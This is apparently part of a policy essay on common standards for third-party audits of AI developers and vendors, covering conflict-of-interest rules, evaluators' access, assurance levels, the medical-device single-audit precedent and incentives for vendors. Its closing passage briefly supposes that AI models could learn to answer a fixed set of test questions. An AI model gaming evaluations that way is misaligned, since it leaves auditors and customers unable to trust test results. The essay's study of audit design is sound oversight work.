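*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of AEF-1. One checklist item covers whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on the checklist was still "No".

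Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 covers control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any shares Anthropic still holds, but even a controlling stake would not violate section 2.2. He notes that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

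Other fields already have rules on competing interests. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. The Forum could copy both rules in a paragraph. A long look-back period would exclude some of the people who know these models best, but under a rule like the heart associations', they could advise the evaluators without deciding the conclusion.

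No look-back period would fix evaluators' dependence on developers for future access.

### The evaluators' open letter

In September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, that sets five conditions. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

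Evaluators should be independent. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Companies should also bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

The third condition, on transparency, would change current practice most. It would let evaluators speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company could redact material only within a fixed time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information. Even the letter's list is open to dispute, since a developer could describe much of its training method as intellectual property.

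Companies should also not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding. The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to customers' data, and can talk privately with staff.

The signatories want companies or governments to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions, but the letter has no means of enforcement. It also concerns companies at the frontier of AI, which might include E, the supplier of the model behind C's agent, but would not include C.

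Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Suppose C claims that its agent never changes a supplier number. D could ask for exactly the records needed to test that claim. If C withheld them, readers would know which claim lacked support. That is more useful than knowing that C had refused "an audit". This approach has two weaknesses. A company might make fewer claims, and an auditor who tests only C's claims about supplier numbers could miss a problem with currencies.

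### Grading the audit

Readers of an audit report also need to know how much the auditor accepted without verifying. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | Evidence | Confidence it gives | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, with tests of a particular system | Conclusions mainly about that system, if the company was truthful | Yes; the best of current practice |
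| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at company-level risks | Conclusions about the company as well as the system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Higher confidence, but not enough to rule out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | No |

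At higher levels, the auditor checks more of what the company supplies, as METR and Redwood did when they compared OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' messages.

AAL-4 is much harder, because the auditor would need to know that the company had left nothing out of either set of records. Cryptographic proofs of which model answered would not show that. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general.

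They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. If E replaced the model behind C's agent, D's finding about the old model would lapse. A lasting certificate would be easier for C to advertise but would soon mislead its customers.

Graded audits let vendors and auditors negotiate the level of an audit, not only whether it happens. A vendor that withholds some evidence can accept an audit at a lower level, and the report will show that it did. However, vendors might all choose the lowest level and advertise themselves as "independently audited", and few customers would look into the claim further.

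### Guidance from governments, developers and researchers

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has since turned to the science of measurement. Its members are ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the document as the network's first, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

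A shared document like this could spare evaluators from learning ten different sets of expectations. However, it offers guidance on method and does not require developers to give anyone access. China is not a member, so the document has less influence on Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, publishing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible.

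The developers' position is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how its member firms use outside assessments. The firms' own teams do the main work, first assessing what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can confirm a safety claim, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. The firms use them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer, so a company could refuse every request it received and still be following the report.

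That position has some merit. A developer may know that its own biology team is better than any available outsider, and an extra assessment would cost money and teach it little. But the developer also decides when its own work needs checking, and customers and the public have most reason to doubt that judgement.

The RUSI report on secure access tries to address developers' security concerns by matching kinds of access with the risks they create and the controls that would reduce them. Its plan for shared governance combines common names for levels of access, practical arrangements for secure access, and a way to learn from experience. Common names would help immediately, since companies and researchers currently mean different things by "grey-box".

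If C objected that D might leak C's logs, D could propose a recognised set of controls for that kind of access, such as reading them on C's premises. C could still refuse, but it would have to explain why those controls were inadequate.

Leon Staufer and three co-authors proposed audit cards in 2025 to standardise audit reports, after finding that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluator's conflicts of interest and level of access. A card has six parts: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the access and resources available, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. D's card for C might record 2,000 test invoices, two weeks of logs, no access to E's model and no outside review. The company could then compare it with the card for a competing agent without reading two long reports.

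STREAM, a narrower standard to which METR staff also contributed, covers what companies should report about their own evaluations. So far it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons.

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it standardises | Who wrote it | Who is bound | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Independence, access and reporting | Evaluators | Evaluators who adopt it | The evaluator reports insufficient access or declines the work |
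| Open letter | Terms for embedded evaluators | The AI Evaluator Forum | Nobody | Public criticism |
| AI Assurance Levels | How much confidence an audit supports | Researchers, including staff of evaluators | Nobody | A lower level, or no audit |
| International network's document | Good practice for evaluators | Government bodies | Nobody | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum report | How developers use outside assessments | Developers' industry body | Nobody | Nothing; refusal is consistent with the report |
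| RUSI report | Access levels and security controls | A research institute, with Google's support | Nobody | Nothing, but security objections are harder to sustain |
| Audit cards | The context that a report must give | Academic researchers | Nobody | The card shows the missing access |

### How common terms could reduce refusals

The most practical benefit is that C's staff spend less time per customer. Suppose a separate audit for one customer takes *a* hours of staff time, while a shared audit takes *s* hours, plus *q* hours to answer each customer's further questions. With *n* customers, the shared audit takes less time when *s* + *nq* < *na*, or *n* > *s*/(*a* − *q*).

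If a separate audit for each customer takes 60 hours, and a shared audit takes 300 plus 5 for each customer's further questions, the shared audit saves a vendor time once it has six customers. A vendor with 40 customers would spend 500 hours instead of 2,400. A vendor with three would spend 315 instead of 180, so it has good reason to prefer separate audits.

These savings depend on customers accepting the shared report. If each customer still sends its own auditor, the standard adds 300 hours to C's workload. A shared audit also has to cover the faults that matter to different customers, which is difficult when they connect the same agent to different systems.

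Standard confidentiality terms would save lawyers' time and remove some of the uncertainty, because the vendor would know before the first meeting what the auditor could copy, who would see it and what the auditor could publish. A vendor that had accepted the terms for one customer would also have trouble telling another that they were unacceptable.

Comparable results give good vendors a reason to take part. Suppose five vendors make 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 wrong payments per 10,000, and customers know only the average, 3. The best two gain by publishing an audit. The average among the other three is now 4, so the vendor with 3 gains by publishing as well. The last two then average 4.5, which gives the vendor with 4 a reason to publish. Only the worst vendor does not publish, and customers can infer that it has the highest error rate.

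If customers assume the worst about vendors that decline an audit, vendors should agree to one in turn, starting with the best. Economists call this unravelling, and it often stops partway in real markets. An audit may cost a vendor more than the extra sales are worth. Customers may not notice which vendors lack an audit, or may find it too expensive to switch. They also need to know that a vendor without a published audit could have had one. Job applicants in New York City could not tell this about employers that posted no audit. A public register that listed all vendors and marked those that declined would make refusals easier to see.

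### A working precedent in medical devices

Medical device makers also faced repeated inspections, because each country's regulator wanted to check the same factory. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets one audit meet the requirements of several regulators. Its five full members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Specialist firms approved by the regulators carry out the audits.

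Few manufacturers joined at first. Halfway through a three-year pilot, regulators had recruited 45 of the 330 companies they were aiming for, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. The pilot was meeting its targets for recruiting and training auditors, but its own report, quoted by RAPS, a professional body for people in medical regulation, named manufacturers' participation as the main challenge. A forum that June had identified 15 areas of concern and 46 tasks to address them.

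The number of participating manufacturing sites then grew from 229 in early 2017 to 6,459 by the third quarter of 2022, according to Abdoo, an associate commissioner at the US Food and Drug Administration.

Canada's licensing rule is the most likely explanation for much of this growth. In December 2015, Canada announced a plan to move its licensing system to the single audit, and it later required the audit for a device licence. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, notes that MDSAP has been compulsory only for manufacturers who want a Canadian licence. By the end of the transition, every holder of such a licence took part, according to Health Canada's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The site counts alone cannot separate the effect of Canada's rule from the appeal of fewer inspections. But the pilot offered the same benefit, and only 45 companies had joined by its halfway point, although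 sign-ups had begun to rise.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), if a manufacturer holds a certificate for one member country and sells in others, its audit must also cover those countries' requirements. An AI standard could use a similar rule to stop a developer from having only its easiest product or market audited.

Health Canada credits the programme with better oversight and higher quality standards. Participation figures cannot confirm that quality standards rose, because they cover audited sites rather than faulty devices. They do show that thousands of competing manufacturers can accept a single audit system and still protect their trade secrets.

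Two differences limit the comparison. MDSAP auditors check a factory's quality management against an ISO standard that predates the programme, and they do not have to predict how a general-purpose system will respond to every possible request. A factory's procedures also tend to change more slowly than an AI model, so auditors can learn more from an annual visit.

### Incentives for vendors

If medical devices are a guide, convenience alone will not persuade large numbers of AI vendors to sign up for a common audit. Government purchasing is probably the easiest way to add pressure, because a public agency can refuse to buy from a vendor without any new legal power over it. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest in areas such as health and defence. Private buyers can also require audits. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System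 Procurement* (2026) lists monitoring, due diligence and an adequate contract among the matters that need expert attention before a purchase.

To get better audit terms, a buyer has to be willing to reject the product. Even the US government, despite its size, got only OpenAI's ordinary term on audit reports. An agency that badly needs a tool may waive its own rule, and vendors will learn to wait for the waiver. They will find it harder to wait out a rule shared by all agencies, like the audit clause that every EU bank needs.

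Insurers can encourage audits by charging lower premiums to the customers of audited developers. Suppose each of C's 40 customers would save $2,000 a year on its premium if C had a recognised audit, for a total of $80,000 a year. If C's 500 hours of staff time cost $100 an hour, the audit would cost $50,000 before the auditor's fee, so the customers could pay C to accept it and perhaps still save money. A common standard matters because 40 insurers will not each study a different report.

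Insurers might prefer to exclude AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues report that some have asked regulators about such exclusions, and urge governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. An insurer that doesn't cover losses from AI has no reason to ask about C's logs. Even an insurer that does cover them needs records of past losses to know whether audited tools cause fewer, and few such records exist for agents.

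Certification can apply to the vendor or to the auditor. Certifying auditors would address the worry that developers will look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an oversight body, similar to the one that inspects American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence evaluators should have.

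The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining accreditation with funding, because companies currently produce the evaluations themselves or choose the vendor that does. Tech Policy Press published a related plan in which leading developers would pay into a common assessment fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. A pooled fund would make an auditor's verdict less dependent on money from the company being audited, but it would not help an auditor if the company refused access.

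Only a law can compel an audit of a vendor that ignores its customers, insurers and reputation. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds American proposals for these assessments in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

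A law that requires an audit without defining one invites a dispute over every request. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, made this point about the EU's draft rules on access to models. It argued that the Commission would create legal certainty and reduce the risk of long court battles by naming weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. A standard can provide similar detail for smaller vendors. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the rules the standard covers.

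### Objections

Critics worry that audited companies, or people close to them, are writing the audit standards. The Frontier Model Forum is openly an industry body. The AI Evaluator Forum's ties are less obvious, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between jobs link its members closely to the industry.

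Transluce's own disclosures partly support this. In 2025 it received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. The donors have no editorial control, but they may well own shares whose value depends on their employer's reputation.

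The evaluators have demanded far more access and freedom to publish than OpenAI and Anthropic have granted, so they are probably not simply serving the industry. AEF-1 and the letter suggest a milder problem, that evaluators are stricter about what developers owe them than about their own conflicts of interest. People with no stake in either side, such as medical-journal editors or the customers who rely on audits, could write the rules on those conflicts.

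Box-ticking is a danger in any audit system, and Brundage and colleagues warn of it themselves. C could hand over every log on a standard list, and D could confirm that each one existed without testing an invoice from Germany. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. A certificate can even do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

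Common standards should specify the steps of an audit but leave the auditor free to choose the tests. Brundage and colleagues, who recommend this, would also let the auditor widen the scope when a problem emerges. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods because few examine both how an organisation built and deployed a system and what the system does. An audit that covers outcomes is harder to pass with good paperwork alone. Legislators should also not give a vendor immunity from lawsuits just because it passed an audit.

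A common standard would burden small firms, as the three-customer vendor shows. A large vendor might welcome an expensive standard because it would keep out competitors. Most of the proposals avoid this problem for now by focusing on frontier developers. For a firm like C, a lighter version could require only a daily log, notice of model changes and a right to ask questions after a serious error. Small firms would also benefit if their suppliers were audited. One audit of E's model could serve hundreds of firms that build on it, so each would pay only for an audit of its own software.

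The last objection is that standards may be set before the science is ready. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of evaluation science and the independence of evaluators. UK AISI lists questions left open at one discussion, including which measures evaluators should prioritise, how much of their methods they should share and how flexible a report template should be. NIST plans a high-level standard for testing AI and does not expect to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing so quickly.

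Rapid change in AI models is a good argument against standardizing audit tests, but a much weaker one against standardizing the terms of an audit. A required set of test questions could be useless within a year, once models had learned to answer them all. But a rule that evaluators must disclose who paid them, how long they had the model and what the developer removed from their report would still make sense for a very different kind of model. Developers will continue to set most of these terms until a common standard does.
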